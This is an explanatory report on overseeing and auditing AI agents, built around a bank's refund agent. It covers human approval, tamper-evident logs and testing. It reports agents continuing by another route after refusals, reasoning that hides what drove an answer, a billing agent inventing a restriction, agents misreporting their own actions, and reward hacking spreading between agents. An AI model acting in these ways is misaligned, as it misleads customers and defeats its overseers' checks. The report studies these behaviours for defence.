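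Anthropic paid 1,053 testers to work with the agent and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it, whereas the automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a case handler paying out the bank's money. However, their refusal rate also fell from about 17% early in the session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. Low stakes do not explain that decline, because the stakes were the same throughout. Anthropic calls this problem approval fatigue, in which people stop looking closely at what they approve (*How we built Claude Code auto mode*).

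People without a technical background do not do well either. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people supervise an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who decided on every action approved 40.3% of the excessive ones:

| Excessive action | Participants who approved it |
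|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm a flight | 88.2% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35.3% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35.3% |
| Buy a $25 lounge pass | 32.4% |
| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 20.6% |

Approving the call to the airport may not have been a mistake, because many travellers would welcome it. But a third of these participants also let the assistant read bank records it did not need. Another group first wrote standing rules for types of action, choosing between "allow", "ask" and "never". They chose "ask" for 81% of the rules, and later approved 66.8% of the excessive actions that came up for approval.

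Skilled reviewers miss errors too. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 programmers an agent whose code sometimes contained a fault that the visible checks did not reveal. They fixed the fault in 28 of 71 tasks. In 79% of the tasks where they missed it, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they found the fault and 5.8 minutes on the others.

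Participants were more alert after seeing the agent fail, but only briefly. They caught 12 of 24 hidden faults immediately after a task in which the agent's code had visibly failed, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second figure is uncertain because it comes from only six people. If it holds, a reliable agent is hard to supervise, because its approvers will usually have just seen a long run of correct requests.

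After a person refuses a request, an agent may try to do the same thing another way. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a software practitioner describes refusing several requests, after which the agent kept working by another route and the practitioner could not tell whether it was still respecting the refusals. At the bank, a refusal should apply to the refund itself, so that the agent cannot reword the request and send it to a different case handler.

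### The dispute over sign-off

The usual advice is to require human approval for actions with serious consequences. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends it before any irreversible or high-value transaction. A case handler may know something not in the file, such as that a merchant has just gone bankrupt, and can stop a payment before the money leaves. Despite its own figures, Anthropic advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

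The objection to human approval is that people cannot keep up. Pinsent Masons' *What new rules for agentic AI in payments might look like* quotes Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, as saying that relying on a person to check all of an agent's actions is "unlikely to be realistic". If the dispute agent pays 1,000 refunds a day and a proper review takes five minutes, reviewing all of them would take 83 hours, a full day's work for about 11 case handlers. If 50 of the refunds exceed £100, reviewing only those would take about four hours.

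*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) draws on decades of research into automation to argue that supervising agents wears down the abilities that supervision requires, including attention, judgement and knowledge of the work. A case handler who approves refunds all day no longer investigates disputes, so after a year or two she may be worse at recognising a false claim. If the agent's developers also count approvals as success in training, the agent may learn to write requests that tired people accept.

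Mitchell and colleagues argue that people's adaptation to search engines is a poor guide to whether they will adapt to agents, because a search engine returns a document to evaluate, whereas an agent asks for permission in the middle of a running plan. They agree that better explanations would help, but not that they would solve the problem, because people seldom read explanations in detail and a wrong one can mislead. The experiments by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues support them on this point.

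Both sides have good reason to oppose asking people to approve everything. People also seem to look more closely at requests that matter. The same users who approved 97% of Anthropic's permission requests rejected 39% of the agent's plans. So it makes sense for the bank to keep human approval but use it for far fewer decisions. None of these studies tested trained case handlers reviewing refunds, so the bank will need to measure how well its own staff do this.

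### Asking less often

The bank could set the level of approval by what an action can cost and how easily someone can undo it:

| Action | Approval |
|---|---|
| Read this customer's transactions | None; the grant sets the limit |
| Refund up to £100 | None, but the payment waits until the next morning |
| Refund between £100 and £1,000 | One case handler |
| Refund above £1,000 | Two case handlers, who decide separately |
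| Change to the agent's own grant | The head of card disputes |

A person can set a limit on amounts once and leave ordinary code to enforce it. The law firm Pinsent Masons suggests that regulators could treat agents' payments this way. A consumer would authorise a budget of, say, £100 a month, and a separate check would establish whether each payment stayed within it. The bank's limit applies to each dispute separately, so a customer who opens ten disputes for £90 each could receive £900 without anyone reviewing the payments. A second limit on each customer's total would prevent this.

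Making actions reversible also reduces the need for approval. If small refunds wait until the next morning, a case handler can cancel a suspicious one overnight. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* includes cancellation periods among its controls but notes that they work only at human speed. The delay helps only if someone checks the refunds while they wait.

Mitchell and colleagues also suggest grouping related actions into one request. A case handler who sees 12 refunds involving the same merchant together may notice a pattern she would miss if they reached her one at a time over a week. However, she might approve the whole group after checking only two or three. The request should therefore list every refund exactly and let her reject any of them. The bank should issue a separate approval for each refund she accepts.

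To find out whether approval works, the bank can plant false requests that the payments system will never pay. Suppose it plants 40 in a month and case handlers reject 30, a catch rate of 75%. If 20 real requests that month also deserved rejection, they probably missed about five. With 40 planted requests, the true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 60% to 86%, and planted errors may be easier to spot than real ones. The bank can also track whether reviews get shorter while the approval rate stays the same. Mitchell and colleagues warn that this is workplace surveillance and that managers may be tempted to use the data to rate staff.

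They recommend breaks, task rotation, and regular practice at doing the work without AI. They also recommend that nobody who benefits from an action should approve it, and that employers drop productivity targets that discourage careful checking. If the bank rewards its case handlers for closing more disputes per hour, they have a reason to approve whatever the agent requests.

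## Recording actions so that the record can be trusted

Suppose a case handler approves a £250 refund, and a year later an auditor asks exactly what she approved and whether the bank paid it. The bank's ordinary software logs may not help. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes log entries from audit records. A log entry is loosely structured text that helps a developer during an incident. An audit record must let an outsider reconstruct what the system did and under whose authority, possibly long afterwards and with access to only part of the data.

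### What an action record contains

*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) proposes recording eight things about each action: the call the model proposed, the policy checks, any human approval, the command that ran, its effects, the material the agent had read, the versions of its software, and any delegation from another agent. The proposed call and the command that ran are recorded separately because software between the model and the service can change a request.

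Here is a full record for a £40 refund by the dispute agent:

| Question | Field | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Which event? | Operation and time | Operation 88213, 1 December 2026, 10:32:07 |
| For whom? | User and case | Customer 20871, dispute 4533 |
| Who acted? | Agent | disputes/refund-agent |
| With which software? | Versions | Model release of 9 November; prompt 14; refund tool 3.2 |
| Under which authority? | Grant | Version 1 of the grant for dispute 4533, from a template approved by the head of card disputes |
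| What did the agent ask for? | Tool call | Refund £40.00 on dispute 4533 to "the customer's account" |
| What would the call affect? | Resolved resource | Account ending 5520, which belongs to customer 20871 |
| What had the agent read? | Sources | References to 38 transactions; hash of the merchant's reply |
| What did the enforcement point decide? | Decision | Allowed under policy version 27, because refunds on this dispute would total £40 |
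| Who approved it? | Approval | None needed, because the total is at most £100 |
| What happened? | Outcome | Payment 550917: £40.00 credited at 10:32:09 |

An action's arguments are as important to record as the action itself. If a log showed only "issue refund", the bank could not tell who received the money or how much they received. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) points out that a draft internet standard for agent identity requires logs to include the requested action, but not arguments such as the recipient.

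For a £250 refund, the approval field would hold the case handler's approval, copied from the system that issues approvals. In one of Zhao's examples, an action looks approved in the agent's own log because the log contains a user's confirmation in a chat window, but the authorization server has no matching grant.

The enforcement point should record its decision before it releases the call, then record the outcome in a second entry with the same operation number. If the payments system times out, the second entry would list the outcome as unknown, and a third would record the actual outcome once the bank learned it. The table combines these entries. Jing cites compliance guidance that also recommends recording each event when it happens instead of reconstructing everything at the end of a task.

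Separate fields make records easier to search. Bindschaedler and colleagues tested this by looking for one particular policy check in a simulated incident. A text search of an ordinary log returned 79 matches, only one of them correct, while a search of the structured records returned only the correct one. The researchers wrote both the incident and the searches, so the gap may be smaller in a real investigation.

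### Why refused calls belong in the log

A log of only allowed calls cannot show that the enforcement point ever refuses anything. If the agent tries to read another customer's payments and the enforcement point stops it, no data leaks, but the attempt may be the only sign that a merchant's attachment contains an injected instruction. Ten such attempts in disputes with the same merchant would be a strong reason to read the merchant's attachments.

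Refusals can also show that a grant is too narrow. If the enforcement point keeps blocking the agent from reading payments from 13 months ago, the head of card disputes can widen the grant before more customers receive wrong decisions.

Software can accidentally leave refused calls out of the log. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined the harness, the software that runs a model's tool calls and usually writes the log. SWE-agent, a widely used coding harness, accepts one tool call at a time. When a model sent three at once, the harness rejected the reply and asked for one call, but logged neither the reply nor the rejection. The logs of 19 of 28 runs were missing calls for this or a similar reason, and nothing in those logs showed a gap.

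### Why the agent's explanation is weak evidence

The refund record has no field for why the agent chose to pay. The bank could ask the agent, or save the reasoning that many models write out before they act. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* recommends logging this reasoning, including plans the agent rejected. Bindschaedler and colleagues leave it out because it varies between models, it may contain private information, and the vendor's contract may forbid customers to log it. More fundamentally, the written reasoning may not describe what caused the action.

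In 2025 Anthropic added hints about the answers to questions for two reasoning models, to test whether the models would mention using them. Some hints were deliberately wrong. According to *Reasoning models don't always say what they think*, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints it used 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1 did so 39% of the time. Both mentioned hints less often on harder questions. Newer models may have different rates.

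At the bank, the hint could be a line in a merchant's attachment claiming that other banks have rejected the same customer's disputes. The agent might refuse her claim because of that line but write a plausible explanation that cites her spending pattern instead.

*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reviews several ways a model's stated reasoning can differ from the process that produced its answer. In one experiment, researchers examined the internal workings of Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59. The model combined a remembered approximation with a separate calculation, but when asked, it described the schoolbook method of carrying the one. In other cases, a model made an error in its written steps and still reached the right answer, so it must have used computation it did not write down.

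Reasoning can also look responsible while the model departs from its task. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) tested whether models stayed faithful to source documents. On one set of sources, 65.1% of the reasoning texts from a Claude Sonnet model argued that the source was misinformation, and the model then gave an unfaithful answer. A reviewer who saw only the reasoning, without the original instruction, could easily mistake this for careful work.

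Some models depend more on their written reasoning steps than others. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) measured how often a step was necessary for the answer. The figure was below 18% for general-purpose models such as GPT-5.4. For OpenAI's o4-mini, which learned to reason through reinforcement learning, it was 74% to 88% on five of six tasks but only 24% on medical questions. A bank therefore cannot assume that a model that depends on its written steps in mathematics will also depend on them in card disputes.

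Reasoning text is still worth having. METR, which evaluates AI models, argues in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* that it is more useful to treat the text as a scratchpad for difficult work than as a complete account of the model's thinking. Barez and colleagues also support using reasoning text for monitoring, and mention a criticism that tests with hints can overstate the problem. If the dispute agent writes "the attachment tells me to pay the old dispute too", an investigator should take that seriously, but the absence of such a sentence is poor evidence that the attachment had no effect.

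A better test is to change the evidence and run the case again. Suppose the agent says it refused a claim because the customer had signed for a delivery. The bank can remove the signed delivery note and rerun the case 20 times. If the agent still refuses every time, the note was probably not decisive. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) used similar experiments and found that some stated reasons were wrong and that nobody could have predicted some actions from the reasoning. Tools for examining a model's internals did not improve the predictions.

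The record can also show whether the agent had enough evidence for an action, whatever its real reason for acting. *From Evidence to Action* (2026) gives an example in which an agent checks one charge and refunds another. The refund may be allowed and the amounts may match, but the list of sources in the action record would show that the agent never looked at the charge it refunded. The list shows what information the agent had, but not which parts of it influenced the model.

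### How a hash chain reveals a change

A hash function turns any text into a short code of fixed length. The same text always gives the same code, and with a good function such as SHA-256, nobody can feasibly find two texts that share one. In a hash chain, each record's code also depends on the code before it:

h_i = H(h_{i−1} || record_i)

Here H is the hash function, || means "joined to", and h₀ is a fixed starting value.

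SHA-256 is too long to calculate by hand, so take a toy function instead: multiply the previous code by 7, add the refund in pounds, and keep the last two digits. Starting from 0, three refunds of £12, £40 and £25 give:

- h₁ = 7 × 0 + 12 = 12
- h₂ = 7 × 12 + 40 = 124, which leaves 24
- h₃ = 7 × 24 + 25 = 193, which leaves 93

Now someone changes the second refund to £90. An auditor recalculates the codes and compares them with the stored ones:

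| Record | Refund after the change | Stored code | Recalculated code | Match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | £12 | 12 | 12 | Yes |
| 2 | £90 | 24 | 74 | No |
| 3 | £25 | 93 | 43 | No |

If the forger replaces the second code with 74, the third code is still wrong, so the forger must replace that too. The whole chain then verifies again, and the auditor can detect the change only if she has a copy of the original final code, 93, that the forger could not alter.

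The toy function also shows why the choice of H matters. Changing £40 to £140 would leave every code the same, because only the last two digits count. With SHA-256, it is infeasible to find a change that leaves the codes the same.

A chain is weakest at its end. If someone deletes the third refund and its code, the first two still verify. Bindschaedler and colleagues edited and deleted entries at ten positions in a log of 10,000. Their chain revealed the changes at nine positions but missed those at the last entry, because no later entry contained its hash.

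### Merkle trees, signatures and outside copies

To check one record in a hash chain, an auditor may have to go through many others. A Merkle tree avoids this by hashing records in pairs until a single code, the root, remains. For four records:

- a = H(record 1), b = H(record 2), c = H(record 3), d = H(record 4)
- left = H(a || b), right = H(c || d)
- root = H(left || right)

To prove that record 3 is in the tree, the bank gives the auditor record 3 and the codes d and left. She calculates c, right and the root, then checks that this root matches the one she already holds. She learns nothing about the other records except these codes. With a million records, she needs only 20 codes.

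Agent Flight Recorder builds a tree for each batch of events and chains the roots together, so a missing batch leaves a visible gap. In tests with batches of 100, the saved codes also revealed changes to the last entry.

A digital signature adds evidence of who produced a root. The enforcement point signs the root with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. However, whoever controls the private key can also sign a false record.

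Anchoring means giving the latest root to a party outside the bank's control. The bank then cannot rewrite old records or keep two versions of its log unnoticed. If it shows one version to a regulator and another to a customer's lawyer, each version has a valid chain, but only one can match the root the outside party holds. In tests by Bindschaedler and colleagues, anchoring detected all ten such forks, while the chain and the Merkle trees alone detected none.

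They anchored roots on a public blockchain. They estimated that batches of 100 would cost $2.30 per 100,000 events on a low-cost network and $6,885 on the main Ethereum network. They consider anchoring worthwhile mainly when two organisations have not agreed on a neutral third party. A bank and its auditor can agree on a timestamping service instead.

Write-once storage prevents anyone from overwriting a record until its retention period ends. Bindschaedler and colleagues consider a hash chain with write-once storage sufficient for internal audits. Neither method protects against an attacker who takes over the recorder and writes false entries from then on. Such an attacker could also rewrite recent entries that the bank had not yet anchored or copied elsewhere. With batches of 100 and one event a second, the attacker could rewrite up to 100 seconds of records.

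### What three designs cost

Kao (2026), in *Constant-Size Cryptographic Evidence Structures for Regulated AI Workflows*, describes a system that hashes a fixed set of fields from each event, such as the input, the output and the model version, and signs the hashes together. The evidence is the same size whether the event was a short lookup or a large medical scan, so its length reveals nothing about the patient. Kao proves that using the same evidence for two different events would require finding two different pieces of data with the same hash.

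*Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) describes a protocol called Sello, in which the service that receives an agent's call signs the receipt, so neither the agent nor the company running it can forge one. The service encrypts the receipt for the agent's owner and publishes it in a public log. The receipt contains hashes of the input and output and records whether the call succeeded, failed or was refused. At the bank, the payments system could sign a receipt for each refund request.

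| Design | Who produces the evidence | Median or average time per event | Size per event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary log, for comparison | The agent's software | 0.020 ms | 272 bytes |
| Agent Flight Recorder | A recorder that intercepts tool calls | 0.048 ms | 512 bytes |
| Constant-size evidence | The system where the event occurs | 0.028 ms | 256 to 384 bytes for 8 to 12 fields, plus a signature |
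| Sello receipt | The service that receives the call | 0.45 ms to create, 0.28 ms to check | 467 bytes |

The table shows that the cryptography adds very little time. Even creating a Sello receipt takes less than a thousandth of a language model's typical response time, though the Sello figures exclude the time needed to send a receipt to a public log. Agent Flight Recorder occasionally takes about 30 milliseconds, when it prepares a blockchain transaction at the end of a batch. The table does not show which design is fastest, because the researchers used different machines and mostly artificial workloads.

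A bigger obstacle is that outside services have little reason to issue receipts, and Figuera reports that no service does so yet. A bank can require its own systems to issue them. But an agent that acts without calling a participating service leaves no receipt, a dishonest service can sign a false one, and a log operator can return only ten receipts when there are twenty.

### Unaltered, complete and true

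A record is unaltered if nobody has changed it since the system wrote it. A set of records is complete if every action has an entry, and true if each entry matches what happened. A hash chain can establish that records are unaltered, but not that they are complete or true, and it can do so only with a trustworthy copy of its latest hash.

| What goes wrong with a £40 refund | Property that fails | Does the chain reveal it? |
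|---|---|---|
| Someone later changes the entry to £90 | Unaltered | Yes, given an outside copy of the latest code |
| The software pays the refund but never logs it | Complete | No |
| The software logs a refund that it never paid | True | No |

Dai and colleagues demonstrated the last two failures. They added a hash chain to a coding harness and made the harness write false logs. In 14 runs it left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had never written. The chain still verified in all 28 runs. They also examined 16 agent frameworks and found none that kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it.

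Careful reading does not reliably reveal whether a log has been altered. The researchers made one change in each of 115 logs and asked readers whether anyone had tampered with them. Claude Sonnet 5 flagged 49% of the altered logs and 5% of the originals. Panels of three people flagged 37% of the altered logs and 10% of the originals. Claude correctly identified the software fault the agent had been working on in 91% of runs, so understanding what a log described did not ensure that it could detect tampering.

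Zhao gives a short proof that no analysis of the agent's own log can solve this. In two possible versions of March, the log contains refunds A and B, each with valid authority. In the first version, those were the only refunds. In the second, the agent also paid refund C without authority, and its software left C out of the log. Because the two logs are identical, a rule that uses only the log must produce the same result for both, so it cannot correctly certify that every refund had authority. Signatures and hash chains don't help, because they are identical too.

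Records can also go missing through ordinary failures. Shaw (2026), in *No Decision Without a Record*, tested an enforcement system that saves each decision to a database before it answers the agent, and gives no permission if it cannot save the decision. Shaw crashed, froze, slowed or disconnected parts of the system in 13 ways. In 70 runs with 155,946 requests, every decision that reached an agent was in the chain.

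Shaw then changed one database setting so that the database confirmed each entry before writing it to disk. When the database crashed, seven decisions that agents had already received vanished from the log. Every chain still passed verification because the lost entries were the newest. An auditor should check this setting, since verifying the chain does not detect this loss.

The safe setting limits speed. On a laptop, the system handled about 58 decisions a second for one customer organisation with acceptable delays. That would be enough for the dispute agent. Even if 20,000 disputes arrived in one weekend and each needed ten tool calls, the system could process all the decisions in about an hour.

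Saving decisions first also means that the log contains actions that never happened. In the tests, the chain contained 287 decisions that never reached the agent and another 4,548 that arrived after its two-second deadline. An entry marked "allowed" therefore does not prove that the bank paid anything, so the action record needs to state the outcome separately.

The bank must also decide what the agent may do when the logging system is down. Shaw's software can either block the call or let it run and save a note on the agent's side that nobody checked the call. Blocking makes sense for refunds and letters, but letting the call run might be acceptable for reading the bank's published dispute rules.

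### Matching the log against the bank's ledger

The payments system writes to the bank's ledger, which the agent's software cannot change. Comparing the two shows which refunds are missing from either. Suppose a day's records contain:

| Enforcement point's log | Bank's ledger | Possible explanation |
|---|---|---|
| £40 to customer 20871 | £40 to customer 20871 | The records agree |
| £60 to customer 21302 | No payment | The payment failed, or the log entry is false |
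| No entry | £60 to customer 20655 | The refund bypassed the enforcement point, or the log lost an entry |

Both columns add up to £100, so comparing totals would reveal nothing wrong. The bank has to match individual refunds in both directions. Tracing each logged refund to the ledger tests whether it happened, and tracing each refund in the ledger to the log tests whether any are missing from the log. Zhao notes that financial auditors already test for both, under the names occurrence and completeness.

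Dai and colleagues measured how well two-way matching works. They kept a second log outside the harness that recorded everything passing between the harness and the model, as well as the programs the harness ran. They then compared the two logs automatically, using matching rules fixed in advance. The comparison found 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered logs. Simply giving a model the second log along with the first hardly improved its answers about what had gone wrong.

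They then asked a model that knew the rules to add false entries that would pass. It succeeded 35 times by copying a genuine sentence, because the rules checked only that the sentence appeared somewhere in the second log. Allowing each genuine sentence to match only once fixed this. The bank needs the same rule, because otherwise two log entries for a £40 refund could both match the same payment, and the customer would appear to have received £80.

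The second record also has to come from a system that observes the event itself. In another experiment, the harness changed a failed test result to a pass before it reached the model or the main log. The log of messages to the model contained the same false result, but the record of the program itself showed that the test had failed. If the dispute agent's software reported to an accounting system that it had paid a refund, the accounting system's entry would not be independent evidence. The payments system should create the entry when the money moves.

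A mismatch does not always show who was responsible. In one of Zhao's examples, a mail server records four emails from an agent's account, but the agent's log contains only three. The agent may have sent the fourth without logging it, or a person may have used the same account. The bank can rule out most such cases by giving its agent a separate identity. A missing approval record does not prove that nobody approved the refund. If a log has been lost, Zhao recommends reporting the question as undecidable and the lost log as a separate fault.

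The ledger records only movements of money. The bank also needs the transaction service's own access log to check what the agent read, and the mail system's record of sent letters to check what the agent wrote to customers. No money moves when a claim is refused, so without those records the bank would have nothing to compare with the agent's own record.

The bank also controls all of these systems, so an administrator with access to them could alter their records to match. Records outside the bank are harder to change. Dai and colleagues retrieved a model vendor's copies of 708 model calls, and all of them matched their second log exactly. For refunds, the customer's statement can provide a similar check.

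Records can agree with each other even if a statement they record is false. The log may correctly show that the customer denied making a payment, and the ledger may correctly show that the bank refunded it, but neither shows whether she was honest.

### Limiting the personal data in the log

The record of the £40 refund contains a customer number, part of an account number and references to her transactions. A full log of tool calls would also include letters and merchants' attachments. The bank can limit who sees them by dividing the record among separate stores:

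| Store | Contents | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|
| Hash chain | Operation numbers, times, decisions and hashes | Internal and external auditors |
| Details | Tool calls, account numbers and letters | Investigators working on a particular case |
| Outside documents | Exact copies of merchants' and customers' attachments | A few named people, for a shorter time |

Agent Flight Recorder separates the details from the chain in this way and can encrypt each event's details with a different key. If an auditor needs three records out of a thousand, the bank gives her three keys. However, the system derives all the keys in a batch from one batch key, so anyone who obtains that key, for example through a court order, can read the whole batch.

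Separate storage also makes deletion possible. Removing an entry breaks a hash chain, but the bank can delete the details and keep their hash, and the chain will still verify. The bank can also destroy the encryption key, which makes any forgotten backups unreadable. In Agent Flight Recorder, destroying one event's key is not enough, because anyone with the batch key can derive it again. A bank that expects to erase individual cases should give each case its own random key. Bindschaedler and colleagues do not claim that destroying keys satisfies the GDPR, since that depends partly on whether the remaining data can still be linked to a person.

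A plain hash does not hide information that is easy to guess. A British account number has eight digits, so there are only 100 million possibilities, and an ordinary computer can hash them all within minutes. Anyone who finds the matching hash learns the account number. The bank can prevent this by adding a long random value to each account number before hashing it, and storing that value with the protected details. If the bank later deletes the value, guessing account numbers will no longer reveal the match.

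If the bank blacks out the customer's name in a letter, the redacted letter no longer matches the hash of the original. Hashing each field separately, as Kao's design does, avoids this problem. The bank can show an auditor the date and the amount, but only the hash of the name. She can check that the visible fields are genuine and that nobody has replaced the hidden one.

Encrypted records can still reveal information through their metadata. Figuera's receipts hide the details of an action, but anyone can see which service signed each receipt and which receipts belong to the same access token. If one of those services were a debt-advice charity, this metadata alone could reveal that a customer was in financial difficulty. The bank does not need to publish its receipts and can keep them in a private log.

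If the bank loses the details of the £40 refund, the hash chain can prove that a record existed but cannot restore it. The bank therefore needs to keep backups of the details and their keys for as long as it may have to explain the decision.

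## Testing whether permitted actions were correct

The record of the £40 refund in dispute 4533 shows that the agent had authority to pay it and that the money arrived, but not that the bank owed the customer £40. Suppose the merchant's reply included a delivery note signed by the customer, and the agent overlooked it. The refund would still be authorised and its record accurate, but the bank would have paid a customer it owed nothing.

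Letters can be wrong in the same way. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) includes a conversation in which a simulated billing agent refuses to open a dispute. The agent invents a restriction, telling the customer that the system automatically closes a charge to disputes once a refund has posted.

### Tests, trace checks and expert review

The bank can look for such errors by testing the agent before release, checking the records of every live case, and having experts decide a sample of live cases again.

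| Evidence | What the bank examines | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Tests before release | Decisions on disputes with known answers | Kinds of dispute that nobody included |
| Automatic trace checks | The steps and amounts in every live case | Bad judgements that break no rule |
| Expert review | The merits of a random sample of live cases | Rare errors |

Before release, the bank can test the agent on settled disputes on which two case handlers agree. The most useful cases fall just inside or just outside a rule's limit. *The Harness Is the Model* (Huyut, 2026) tested agents in a simulated bank where customers could withdraw from a loan within 14 days, using loans signed 5, 13, 14, 15 and 30 days earlier. It counted forbidden actions and wrongful refusals separately, since an agent that refuses everything never takes a forbidden action.

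The simulated bank's tools carried out every action an agent requested, including forbidden ones. The dispute agent's tests should work this way too, because an enforcement point that blocks mistakes also hides how often the agent makes them.

Testers should score an agent's actions rather than its messages. In 26% of the violations Huyut found, the agent told the customer it had not taken an action that it had just taken. Someone who read only the conversation would have counted these as correct refusals.

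In expert review, case handlers should decide each sampled dispute from the original evidence before they see the agent's decision, so that it does not sway them. The bank should sample refusals separately from refunds. Complaints are a poor substitute for sampling refusals, because many customers who are wrongly refused will accept the decision.

### Checking a trace against a rule

A trace is the recorded sequence of events in one case. Suppose the bank has this rule for disputes about undelivered goods: no refund before the merchant's reply or the deadline. Software can check it as follows:

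- For every refund at step *j*, there must be an earlier step *i* < *j* in the same dispute at which the merchant replied or its deadline passed.

Here are two disputes over £40 pairs of shoes. In both, the bank gave the merchant until 16 November to reply.

| Step | Dispute 4610 | Dispute 4611 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 November: customer opens the dispute | 2 November: customer opens the dispute |
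| 2 | 2 November: bank writes to the merchant | 2 November: bank writes to the merchant |
| 3 | 9 November: merchant admits it lost the parcel | 4 November: agent refunds £40 |
| 4 | 9 November: agent refunds £40 | 9 November: merchant admits it lost the parcel |
| Result | Pass: the reply comes before the refund | Fail: neither a reply nor the deadline comes before the refund |

The bank owed both customers £40 and paid both, so both cases would pass a check of the final balances. In dispute 4611 the agent was right by luck, and the merchant in the next dispute might have sent a signed delivery note.

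The rule would be wrong for payments the customer did not authorise. UK law generally requires banks to refund those by the end of the next business day, whether or not the merchant has replied. A trace check is only as reliable as the rule it applies, so someone who knows the law should approve each rule.

This rule also does not check that the agent opened the reply. The bank can add a rule for that, but a rule about the order of steps cannot show that the agent understood what it read. *trajectory-judge* (2026) lists requirements for an online shop's refund agent. Code can check some of them, such as whether the agent refunded exactly the authorised amount, but a person or a model judge has to check others, such as whether the agent asserted only what the evidence supports.

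Agents often reach the right result by a faulty process. *CXBench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 120 customer-service tasks in six regulated fields, including banking. The agents reached the right outcome in 69.3% of runs, but 80.1% of those successful runs broke at least one process rule. In one example, an agent files a dispute correctly but does not tell the customer that the bank needs written confirmation, as US rules require in that case. The benchmark is strict, since a single minor breach fails a run, and it relies on a language model to judge part of the process. It also tests compliance with its own version of the rules, so a failed run does not establish that the agent broke the law.

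Huyut found almost no violations of rules about the order of steps, such as confirming a customer's identity before disclosing a balance. This is compatible with the CXBench result, since many of CXBench's rules concern what the agent must tell the customer. The bank should probably put more effort into checking letters than into checking the order of tool calls.

Testing should also measure how many of the required checks ran. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) defines coverage as the share of required checks that ran before their deadlines, and recommends reporting it for each type of check. Suppose 990 refunds needed a check on the amount, which always ran, and 10 needed a check on the age of the payment, which never ran. Overall coverage is 990 ÷ 1,000 = 99%, but coverage for the payment-age check is 0%.

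### What 300 clean cases prove

Suppose the agent decides 300 test cases and gets every one right. If its true failure rate is *p*, the chance that *n* independent cases all come out right is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. For 300 cases, 0.05^(1/300) is about 0.990, so the bound is about 1%. If each test case covers one action and the agent takes 10,000 actions a day, it could make up to about 100 errors a day.

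| Clean cases | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Errors a day at 10,000 actions |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | Up to 950 |
| 300 | 1.0% | Up to 100 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | Up to 10 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | Up to 1 |

The agent may make no errors, but 300 cases are too few to show it. A single failure in 300 raises the upper bound on its error rate to about 1.6%, and the bank would then need about 475 cases in total, with no further failures, to bring it back to 1%. If engineers fix the fault, they need new cases for the next test, because they have adjusted the agent to the original 300 and a clean result on those would be weaker evidence than before.

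The same method works for expert review. If case handlers review 400 random live disputes and find six wrong decisions, the observed error rate is 1.5% and the upper bound is about 3%.

### Why the true rate may be higher

The calculation assumes that the cases are independent, that they resemble live cases, and that the agent stays the same.

Running 30 disputes ten times each gives 300 results but not 300 independent cases. If the agent always decides a given dispute the same way, the repeats add no information. If it also makes no errors, the 95% upper confidence bound on its error rate is 9.5%, instead of the 1% that 300 independent cases would give.

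Live failures can also depend on each other, especially when agents share their work. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) placed agents in networks of 256 and recorded which ones cheated to pass an automated check. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. In a separate experiment, 34% of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat that an AI reviewer had rejected. If a bank lets dispute agents read each other's case notes, one bad shortcut could therefore spread to many cases, even though each agent passed its tests alone. Rejecting the first bad decision would not be enough if other agents could still read how the shortcut worked.

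Even thousands of test cases can understate the failure rate if they don't represent live cases. Suppose all 300 test cases concern payments from the past year, but 2% of live disputes concern older ones. The tests give no upper limit on the failure rate for older payments. If the agent gets all of those disputes wrong, and its failure rate on the rest is at most 1%, the overall rate could be as high as 0.98 × 1% + 0.02 × 100%, or about 3%.

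Errors tend to cluster this way. In Huyut's simulated bank, agents made almost no mistakes on most kinds of rule but decided only 67% to 71% of loan-withdrawal cases correctly, because they miscounted days. They also made many errors on the 13-month limit for reporting unauthorised payments, which the dispute agent has to apply too. Having a second copy of the model review decisions reduced overall violations from 9.6% to 6.4% but did not help with loan withdrawals, probably because the reviewer miscounted the same way. The bank should have ordinary code count the days and give the agent the answer.

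Finally, the 300 results apply only to the system that produced them. Huyut kept each of four models fixed and changed the harness around it. One model decided 93.6% of cases correctly when a reviewer checked its actions, and 82.1% when it had to search for the bank's rules instead of having them in its prompt. Another model performed about equally well in every harness. All four were moderate-sized models that a bank could run on its own computers, so stronger models may vary less between harnesses.

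### Getting it right every time

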